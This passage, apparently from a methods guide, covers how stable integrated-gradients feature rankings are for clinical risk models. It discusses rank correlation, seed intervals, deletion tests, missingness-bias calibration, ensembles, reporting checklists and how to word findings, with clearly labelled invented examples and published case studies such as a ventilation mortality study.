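To compare missing-value encodings, the analyst can write the baseline as a raw record with its gaps marked, then apply each encoding to it. If only some setups have a mask, the mask's attributions should count towards the same groups in every setup that has one. Otherwise, a group's score could fall only because credit moved to the mask.

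### Measures of stability

**Rank correlation** compares two complete rankings. If there are $g$ groups and $d$ is the difference between a group's two ranks, Spearman's version is

$$r=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{g(g^2-1)} .$$

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. With three groups, swapping either the first two or the last two gives 0.5, although only swapping the first two changes the top group.

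**Overlap of the top groups** considers only the top $k$. The Jaccard index divides the number of groups on both lists by the number on at least one. It can make agreement seem weaker than it is. In *A comparative analysis of graph neural networks and classical machine learning*, a study of antibiotic resistance that used another attribution method, the top-50 lists from five seeds had an average index of 0.32, even though two lists shared about 24 of their 50 entries on average and 19 entries were on all five lists. The index can also overstate agreement when there are few groups. With three groups, any two top-two lists share at least one, so the index can't fall below 1/3.

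**Sign agreement** is the share of trainings in which a group's mean signed attribution has the same sign as in the main setup. The signs from five seeds can easily agree by chance. If a group's true mean effect is zero, with positive and negative results equally likely, all five signs match each other in 1 out of 16 cases.

**Interval width** shows how precisely the seeds determine an average score. If $s$ is the standard deviation across five seeds, the 95% interval for the mean is

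$$\text{mean}\pm2.78\,\frac{s}{\sqrt5}\approx\text{mean}\pm1.24s ,$$

so its width is about $2.5s$. For scores of 0.30, 0.33, 0.35, 0.36 and 0.41, the mean is 0.35 and the interval runs from 0.30 to 0.40. A single new training could easily fall outside it, because the interval describes the average. The interval for one new training is $\pm3.0s$, or 0.23 to 0.47.

To compare two groups, the analyst should compute the difference between their scores in each training run and then find the interval for that difference. Checking whether two separate intervals overlap ignores any correlation between the groups' scores.

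### An invented example

The scores below are invented averages over five seeds for four of the seven setups. The last column shows the laboratory score minus the drug score, with its 95% interval. This difference has a standard deviation of 0.03 across seeds in every setup.

| Setup | Vital signs | Laboratory tests | Drugs | Laboratory minus drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.02 (−0.02 to 0.06) |
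| Min-max scaling | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.02 (−0.02 to 0.06) |
| Last value carried forward | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.20 | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.03) |
| Two tasks | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.22 | −0.05 (−0.09 to −0.01) |

Vital signs rank first in every row and lead the next group by at least 0.11. Laboratory tests and drugs swap places twice, each time for a different reason.

The 95% interval for a change between two setups extends about 1.5 standard deviations to either side, or 0.044 here. Carrying the last value forward changes the laboratory-minus-drugs difference by −0.03, which is within seed variation. The main setup's interval for this difference includes zero, so the order of the two groups was unclear even before the change. Training on two tasks changes the difference by −0.07, which seed variation is unlikely to explain, so it seems to change how the model uses laboratory tests and drugs.

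The rank correlation with the main setup is 0.5 for both swaps, so it doesn't distinguish them. The differences and their intervals are more informative, though with many setups and groups a few intervals will exclude zero by chance.

### Checks that leave the setup untested

Agreement between attribution methods is weak evidence of stability when they all explain the same trained model, as in *MAC-Net*. Arends and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between two closely related gradient methods applied to the same networks, far higher than most methods achieved across seeds. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) combines integrated gradients with two other methods and slightly perturbs the inputs to test whether similar patients get similar explanations from one network. The analyst would still have to retrain the model to learn whether another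 setup gives the same ranking.

Attributions that are stable across seeds may still not describe the model. In the electrocardiogram study, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had the highest correlation across seeds, at 0.82. But when Arends and colleagues replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, SmoothGrad's maps remained somewhat correlated with the originals. Some of its stability may therefore come from the shape of the heartbeat.

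Two models can be equally accurate but have different attributions. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) proves that two classifiers can assign the same label to every input but have arbitrarily different gradients almost everywhere. Suppose one model outputs $x_1$, another outputs $x_1(1+x_2^2)$, and both predict death when the output is positive. They always predict the same label, so their accuracies are equal on any dataset. With the baseline $(0,0)$, the attributions to $x_1$ and $x_2$ at $(1,2)$ are 1 and 0 for the first model, but 2.33 and 2.67 for the second.

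### Deletion tests and fill values

A deletion test replaces the highest-ranked inputs with a fill value and measures how much the prediction changes. In the risk-score example, replacing the patient's values one at a time with the training means lowers the score by 0.6 for pressure and 1.0 for lactate. Replacing them with zeros lowers it by 3.0 for pressure and 1.6 for lactate, so pressure now seems more important than lactate.

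These changes equal the attributions computed from the corresponding baselines, as they do in any model that is a sum of one-feature functions. If an analyst uses the baseline as the fill value, the test will therefore support the attributions whichever baseline was chosen. Interactions between features make the match inexact but don't usually remove this bias.

Filling in values can also create inputs unlike anything in the training data. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out parts of photographs and found that a standard image classifier often responded to the pattern of black patches. Removing patches in the order given by LIME changed the classifier's predictions about as quickly as removing them at random. When they computed LIME explanations with eight different fill colours, the lists of top features agreed little more than random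 lists would. Dropping the patches from a vision transformer's input avoided most of these problems.

Two models that agree on real patients can therefore give different results in a deletion test. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) bound this difference in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*. If two models' predicted probabilities differ by at most 0.01 on realistic records and by up to 1 on unrealistic ones, and 10% of the filled-in records are unrealistic, then by a version of their argument, the models' average predictions over the filled-in records could differ by about $0.9\times0.01+0.1\times1\approx0.11$. Drawing fill values that fit the patient's remaining data reduces the bound to 0.01, but estimating which values fit is difficult.

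#### Calibrating the response to missing inputs

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, try to correct the model's response to filled-in inputs without retraining it. They measure the bias by comparing the classes that the model predicts before and after random deletions. If $p_c$ is the share of original inputs predicted as class $c$, and $q_c$ is the share after deletion, the bias is

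$$\sum_c q_c\ln\frac{q_c}{p_c} .$$

For example, if deletion raises the share predicted healthy from 50% to 80%, the bias is 0.19.

The method, called MCal, replaces the model's logits $z$ with $Wz+b$. Sridhar and colleagues choose the matrix $W$ and vector $b$ so that predictions after deletion match the model's original predictions as closely as possible. They fit a separate correction for each deletion rate. With two classes, each correction has six parameters, and fitting took no more than five seconds in their timing test.

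The tests of MCal covered eight medical datasets: three of images, two of exam questions and three of tabular data. MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining the model on inputs with deletions, though a version that used a single correction for all deletion rates usually did worse than retraining. On brain scans, after calibration, the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest were better at preserving the original prediction. On two tabular datasets, the tree model's built-in handling of missing values produced more bias than filling them in with the mean.

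The bias measure compares only class totals, so it misses changes that cancel out. If deletion changes the prediction for ten patients from healthy to sick and for ten others from sick to healthy, the measured bias is zero. Sridhar and colleagues also treat a smaller change in prediction after the top features are deleted as a better result, because the model is then more robust. In an ordinary deletion test, a larger change is better because it suggests that the ranking identified the right features.

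The MCal paper did not test integrated gradients, and MCal would probably help it less. Because integrated gradients is linear in the output, a fixed $W$ and $b$ would only mix the attributions of the original logits. The gradients along the path would still come from the same unrealistic inputs. MCal seems more useful for making deletion tests fairer.

#### The clinical time-series benchmark

The study by Fan and colleagues, which supports integrated gradients on hospital records, relies on deletion tests. They trained three networks on each of three tasks: predicting death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The datasets contained 137,778 to 220,853 patients or samples, of which they explained about 1,000 per task. They scored each method as

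$$\text{comprehensiveness}\times(1-\text{sufficiency}) ,$$

where comprehensiveness is the fall in predicted probability after deleting the high-ranked features, and sufficiency is the fall after deleting the low-ranked ones. Falls of 0.4 and 0.1 would give a score of 0.36.

Integrated gradients beat random rankings in all nine comparisons, which would happen once in 512 times if each comparison were an independent coin toss. It beat SHAP in seven of the nine, which is weaker evidence, since seven or more wins would happen 9% of the time under the same assumption. However, the nine results aren't independent, because the three networks for each task share the same data.

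Testing several tasks and networks shows that the method's advantage isn't limited to one model. However, the paper gives only one set of accuracy figures for each combination, with no spread across seeds, and doesn't state what replaced the deleted features. It also compares attribution methods, so it doesn't show whether heart rate or lactate would keep its rank under another scaling or encoding. An analyst could extend the benchmark by retraining each network with several seeds and encodings and repeating the deletion tests with at least two fill values.

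### Averaging over an ensemble

An analyst who has trained five seeds can average their predictions and explain the resulting ensemble. As noted earlier, this gives the same result as averaging the members' attributions. Integrated gradients is linear in the output, so for $B$ models with the same input and baseline,

$$A_{t,d}\Big(\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^BF_b\Big)=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^BA_{t,d}(F_b) .$$

Both averages must use the same output, because averaging the attributions for the logits doesn't explain the average probability.

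The two approaches give different results for many other importance measures. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* studies one such measure, the increase in prediction error when a model is retrained without a feature. Averaging this score over several models keeps the errors of the individual models, while computing it for the ensemble reduces them. In a test on 46,382 people, an ensemble of ten tree-based models explained 62% of the variance in body mass index from blood proteins, compared with an average of 54% for its members. The paper therefore recommends measuring importance on the ensemble.

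For integrated gradients, scoring the ensemble and averaging its members' scores give different results only if the analyst takes absolute values, because attributions of opposite sign can cancel between models in the ensemble's score, as they can between patients. The ensemble's score describes the ensemble's prediction, while the average of the members' scores describes how strongly a typical member uses the group of inputs.

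Averaging over seeds reduces variation because the random deviations of separate training runs partly cancel. If the deviations are independent and each has standard deviation $\sigma$, the average over $B$ seeds has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt B$. With $\sigma=0.03$, this is 0.013 for five seeds and 0.003 for 100.

Averaging over models doesn't shrink the effect of the setup, because every model shares it. In the invented table, an average over 1,000 two-task models would still put drugs ahead of laboratory tests by about 0.05. Averaging over setups as well doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on which setups the analyst includes. Drugs lead by an average of 0.005 over all four rows, but laboratory tests lead by 0.01 if the two-task row is left out.

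An ensemble can also hide disagreement between its members. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Matijevic and Yau, 2026) found that ensembles gave more stable predictions, but their members used the predictors in different ways. *Using model explanations to guide deep learning models towards consistent explanations* (Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, 2022) trained the members to give similar explanations, which raised their consistency score from 0.024 to 0.101 on hospital records from MIMIC-IV. This agreement comes partly from the training objective, so it is weaker evidence than agreement between models trained separately.

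If a hospital predicts with the ensemble, the averaged attributions are the right ones to show. If it uses only one of the five networks, doctors need that network's own attributions, and the spread across the other four shows how much those attributions might change after the next retraining.

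## Reporting the result

An analyst who follows the steps so far may end up with 65 trained networks and a spreadsheet of group scores, but readers usually see only one ranking and a paragraph of methods. To judge the ranking, readers need to know which choices produced it and what results the analyst got from the other choices they tried.

### What to disclose

The example entries in this table are for an invented model that predicts death in hospital.

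| Item | Example entry | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Explained output | Probability of death, predicted 24 hours after admission | Another head, time step or scale can give another ranking |
| Scaling, and its order relative to filling gaps | Standardisation with observed training values, then filling | The order affects which raw value zero represents |
| Placeholder and mask | Training mean; one mask entry per value | They affect how much attribution gaps can get |
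| Baseline in original units | Pressure 120, lactate 1.5, same gaps as the patient; predicted risk 0.08 | Attributions explain the difference from this record |
| Integration steps and completeness gap | 128 steps; largest gap 0.002; scores unchanged at 256 steps | Numerical error can change a ranking |
| Grouping rule | Signed sum per patient, then absolute value, then mean over 1,000 test patients; file of groups attached | Other summaries can reverse the order |
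| Seeds | Five per setup, with every score published | They show how much scores vary when the setup stays the same |
| Alternatives tried | Nine setups, two of them dropped for low accuracy | Readers can't otherwise tell a stable result from a selected one |

The last row is the easiest to omit, but readers would have the most trouble reconstructing it. It should include the setups that the analyst dropped and why, because agreement among seven setups is less convincing if five others disagreed and were left out.

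### A ventilation study from 2021

In *Machine learning predicts mortality based on analysis of ventilation parameters* (2021), Mamandipoor, Frutos-Vivar and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 12,755 intensive-care admissions in 37 countries to predict which patients on mechanical ventilation would die. The team then ranked the inputs using integrated gradients with a baseline of zero.

For all patients, the top three inputs were creatinine, the oxygenation ratio (blood oxygen relative to inhaled oxygen) and blood pH. For the 2,674 admissions with respiratory disorders, they were pH, PEEP (the pressure the ventilator maintains between breaths) and bilirubin, a marker of liver function.

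The article describes its data preparation fairly well, but its main text leaves out much of what a reader needs to interpret the rankings.

| Item | What the main text gives |
|---|---|
| Explained output | A two-class mortality prediction, but not which class, or whether a probability or a logit |
| Scaling | Standardisation after filling gaps |
| Placeholder and mask | Last value carried forward, otherwise the training median; no mention of a mask |
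| Baseline | Zero, without its meaning in original units or its predicted risk |
| Steps and completeness gap | Neither |
| Grouping rule | Nothing on how the team combined time steps and patients |
| Seeds | Repeated cross-validation for accuracy, but not which fitted network the ranking explains |
| Alternatives tried | Separate rankings for two sets of patients, but no other baseline |

The networks received standardised inputs, so zero was presumably the mean of the filled data. Bilirubin, which was missing 26% of the time, had a standard deviation more than twice its mean, so its median was probably well below the mean. A patient with no bilirubin measurement would then have appeared to have a healthier liver than average, and the missing test could have received an attribution. The text doesn't give the number of patients affected.

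The two rankings may also have used different baselines. The oxygenation ratio averaged about 246 across all patients but 204 in the respiratory group. If the team standardised each group separately, a baseline of zero represented worse lung function in the respiratory group, which might help explain why the ratio dropped out of the top three. Seed variation could also have contributed, since the two networks were trained separately.

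Some inputs were also redundant. Driving pressure is plateau pressure minus PEEP, so a network can shift weight among the three with little effect on its predictions. A combined score for the three pressures would have been easier to interpret than PEEP's rank alone.

Mamandipoor and colleagues conclude that organ function matters even for patients admitted with lung problems. Adding creatinine, bilirubin, pH and blood carbon dioxide raised the AUROC from 0.72 to 0.79 for all patients and from 0.75 to 0.79 for the respiratory group. These results support the conclusion better than the attribution rankings do, because they don't depend on a baseline input.

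### What reporting guidelines ask

The ventilation study followed STROBE, a guideline for observational studies. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) later provided a 27-item checklist for clinical prediction models, including those that use machine learning. Under this checklist, researchers should describe preprocessing, any rescaling of the predictors and how they handled missing data. They should also report how much data is missing and specify the model's output, such as a probability or a class. Two further items cover the limitations that missing data create and what users should do when an input is unavailable.

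No item in the main checklist covers feature importance or explanations, so a paper could satisfy all 27 items and still publish a feature ranking without naming the baseline. The ventilation study already reports most of what the checklist covers on missing data and scaling, so following the checklist would not have filled most of the gaps in the table above.

One item covers whether the analysis code is available. Shared code that included the attribution step would reveal most of the missing details, although readers would have to work out the baseline's original units themselves. Collins and colleagues describe their items as a minimum and let researchers put details in supplementary material, so a table of attribution settings could go there.

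### Wording a finding by its strength

"Laboratory tests matter most" is a poor summary of any attribution result. "Matter" could refer to the patient's health, the model's accuracy or its output, and the sentence omits the model and the baseline. The right wording depends on how stable the ranking was. The numbers below are invented.

Laboratory tests rank first in every setup, and the 95% interval for their lead excludes zero each time. The analyst could write, "In all seven setups, laboratory tests had the largest average attribution to the predicted risk of death, relative to a patient with average values (8 to 10 percentage points, compared with 4 to 6 for vital signs)." The sentence gives the number of setups because an eighth might produce a different ranking.

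If all seeds give the same order in the main setup but another reasonable setup gives a different one, the analyst could write, "When we filled gaps with the mean, laboratory tests led vital signs by 3 points (95% interval 1 to 5). When we carried the last value forward, vital signs led by 2 points (1 to 3)." Leaving out the second sentence would hide that the order depends on how gaps are filled.

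A ranking is unstable when the order changes between seeds and the interval for the lead includes zero even in the main setup. The analyst could write, "Laboratory tests and vital signs had similar average attributions (7 and 6 points), and their order changed between random seeds, so we do not rank them." Reporting this is still useful because it helps other researchers avoid building on a ranking from a single training run.

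A ranking can also be stable for only some of the feature groups. In the invented example from the previous section, vital signs ranked first in all four setups, but the order of laboratory tests and drugs changed between setups. The analyst can report that vital signs ranked first and leave the other two groups unranked.

### Showing ranges

In that example, the ranges across the four setups give a different impression from a bar chart of the main setup alone. The chart would show scores of 0.35, 0.21 and 0.19, and most readers would conclude that laboratory tests rank second.

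| Group | Main setup | Range across setups |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs | 0.35 | 0.31 to 0.36 |
| Laboratory tests | 0.21 | 0.17 to 0.21 |
| Drugs | 0.19 | 0.18 to 0.22 |

A good chart would have a row for each group, a dot for each setup's average and a thin line for the spread across its seeds. Since overlap between two groups' ranges doesn't show which group ranks higher, a second panel should plot the difference between neighbouring groups in each setup. Here, the laboratory-minus-drugs difference ranges from −0.05 to 0.02.

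A range across setups isn't a confidence interval. Adding setups can widen the range but never narrow it, so an analyst who tests more setups will tend to report a wider range. The caption should give the number of setups so readers can take this into account.

Publishing only the most favourable setup can produce a finding where no real difference exists. Suppose laboratory tests and drugs have the same true average score in each of seven setups, and the errors are independent. The chance that laboratory tests score higher in at least one setup is $1-(1/2)^7$, or 99%. With five seeds per setup and a standard deviation of 0.03 for the difference, the most favourable setup would show an average lead of about 0.02, as large as the lead in the main setup above.

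### A dementia score that reports both rankings

The UK Biobank dementia score by Kavaklı and Tek is a good example of reporting a ranking under two policies for missing data. Their main model used data with missing values filled in randomly. They then refitted it on the same 38 features with the missing values left in, so that the model could respond to them directly.

The same six features ranked highest both times: age, a genetic risk score for Alzheimer's disease, long-standing illness or disability, the number of medications, a liver enzyme and the APOE ε4 gene variant. Most of the changes were in the middle of the ranking and were only a few places. Length of mobile phone use moved the most, falling from 25th to 34th. Kavaklı and Tek publish both rankings and base their interpretation mainly on features that ranked highly in both.

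They also report how consistently each feature was selected. Random filling gives different data each time, so they repeated the selection with ten seeds. Each run selected between 40 and 59 features, and the final 38 are those selected in at least eight runs. Of these, 29 were selected in all ten runs, five in nine and four in eight. The paper also names the features that just missed the cutoff, such as glucose and urea, which were each selected in seven runs. Readers can use these counts to apply a stricter cutoff without rerunning the selection.

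The check could not include features that are useful only when gaps are visible, because the 38 available features had already been selected under random filling. The comparison also uses one fitted model for each policy, so seed variation may explain part of the fall in phone use. The scores come from SHAP applied to decision trees, with one row of data per person, so the finding of stability may not carry over to integrated gradients on sequences, although the reporting practice does.

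### Claims about raising or lowering a feature

Even a perfectly stable ranking can't justify a sentence such as "Raising lactate raises the predicted risk", because, as noted earlier, a positive attribution doesn't imply that a larger value raises the output. The theorem that Bilodeau and colleagues prove is more general. Suppose someone sees only a feature's attribution and has to decide whether the model's output rises or falls with the feature, within a distance $\delta$ of its current value. Let specificity be the probability of a correct answer when the output rises, and sensitivity the probability of a correct answer when it falls, each for the least favourable model of that kind. For any decision rule,

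$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

If a rule is right at least 90% of the time for every rising model, there are falling models for which it is right at most about 10% of the time. Random guessing already reaches this bound. The same bound applies to any other pair of behaviours, such as "responds to small changes" and "doesn't respond".

The theorem needs three assumptions.

- The attribution method satisfies completeness. If the model is a sum of one-feature functions, the method also gives each feature the attribution of its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both conditions.
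- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and its baseline value is more than $\delta$ away. With many baselines, some of them must be.
- The possible models include functions that behave in either way near the current value and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Reasonably large ReLU networks meet this condition, but linear models don't.

An example with one feature shows why the theorem holds. The patient's lactate is 4, the baseline is 0 and $\delta$ is 0.5. Each model below is one straight line from 0 to 3.5 and another from 3.5 to 4.5.

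| Model | Slope near 4 | Output at 4 | Output at 0 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| B | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| C | +0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.2 |

Models A and B have the same attribution, but more lactate raises the predicted risk in A and lowers it in B. Models A and C behave identically for inputs close to the patient's, but their attributions have opposite signs.

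By the same argument, an attribution of zero can't establish that the model ignores small changes in the feature. Such claims may still be true, but they need other evidence.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and attributions may be more reliable for trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues also consider the average case for simple models of the form $ax^n-x$ at $x=1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They report that the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for 25% to 50% of these models, under a condition on the baseline's average $x^n$. But this result also seems to need baseline values that average about zero. With $n=2$, the signs disagree for 31% of models when baselines of −0.9 and 0.9 are used equally often, but for only about 1% with a single baseline of 0.9, which meets the stated condition. A baseline close to the input can thus make the sign much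 more reliable.

They trained ten networks on each of eight real datasets, five tabular and three image, and tested whether attributions showed the direction and size of a model's response to small changes. Integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. A baseline of zeros, which was the mean for the tabular data, generally did worse than a baseline of minimum values. Plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, probably because they measure the response to small changes directly.

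None of these networks took sequences as input, so it is uncertain how large the problem is for hospital records. The results are compatible with the deletion tests by Fan and colleagues, in which integrated gradients did well, because deleting an input is usually a larger change than moving it by a tenth of its range, and a method can be informative about one change but not the other.

### Testing the narrower claim directly

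Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing a feature directly by changing its value and running the model again, and this gave the correct answers in their experiments. They made 20 copies of a record, changed one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and compared the outputs. An analyst can do the same for lactate in seconds.

The number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, one estimate is that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases in which a 5% change in the features can shift the output by more than 1%. This estimate assumes a known limit on how steeply the output can change. The number of runs is rarely a problem for one feature or a few chosen combinations.

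The published sentence should describe the test. An analyst could write, "Raising the latest lactate reading by 1 mmol/L, with all other measurements unchanged, increased the predicted risk in 870 of 1,000 test patients, by a median of 2 percentage points," instead of "Raising lactate raises the risk." The longer sentence describes the model's response, so it doesn't imply that lowering a patient's lactate would help.

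With sequences, the analyst also has to keep the altered record consistent. If the pipeline carries values forward, changing the latest lactate reading means changing its copies too. In the ventilation data, raising PEEP by 2 means either lowering driving pressure by 2 with plateau pressure held fixed, or raising plateau pressure by 2 with driving pressure held fixed. The model's output may differ between these cases, so the analyst should report which pressure was held fixed.
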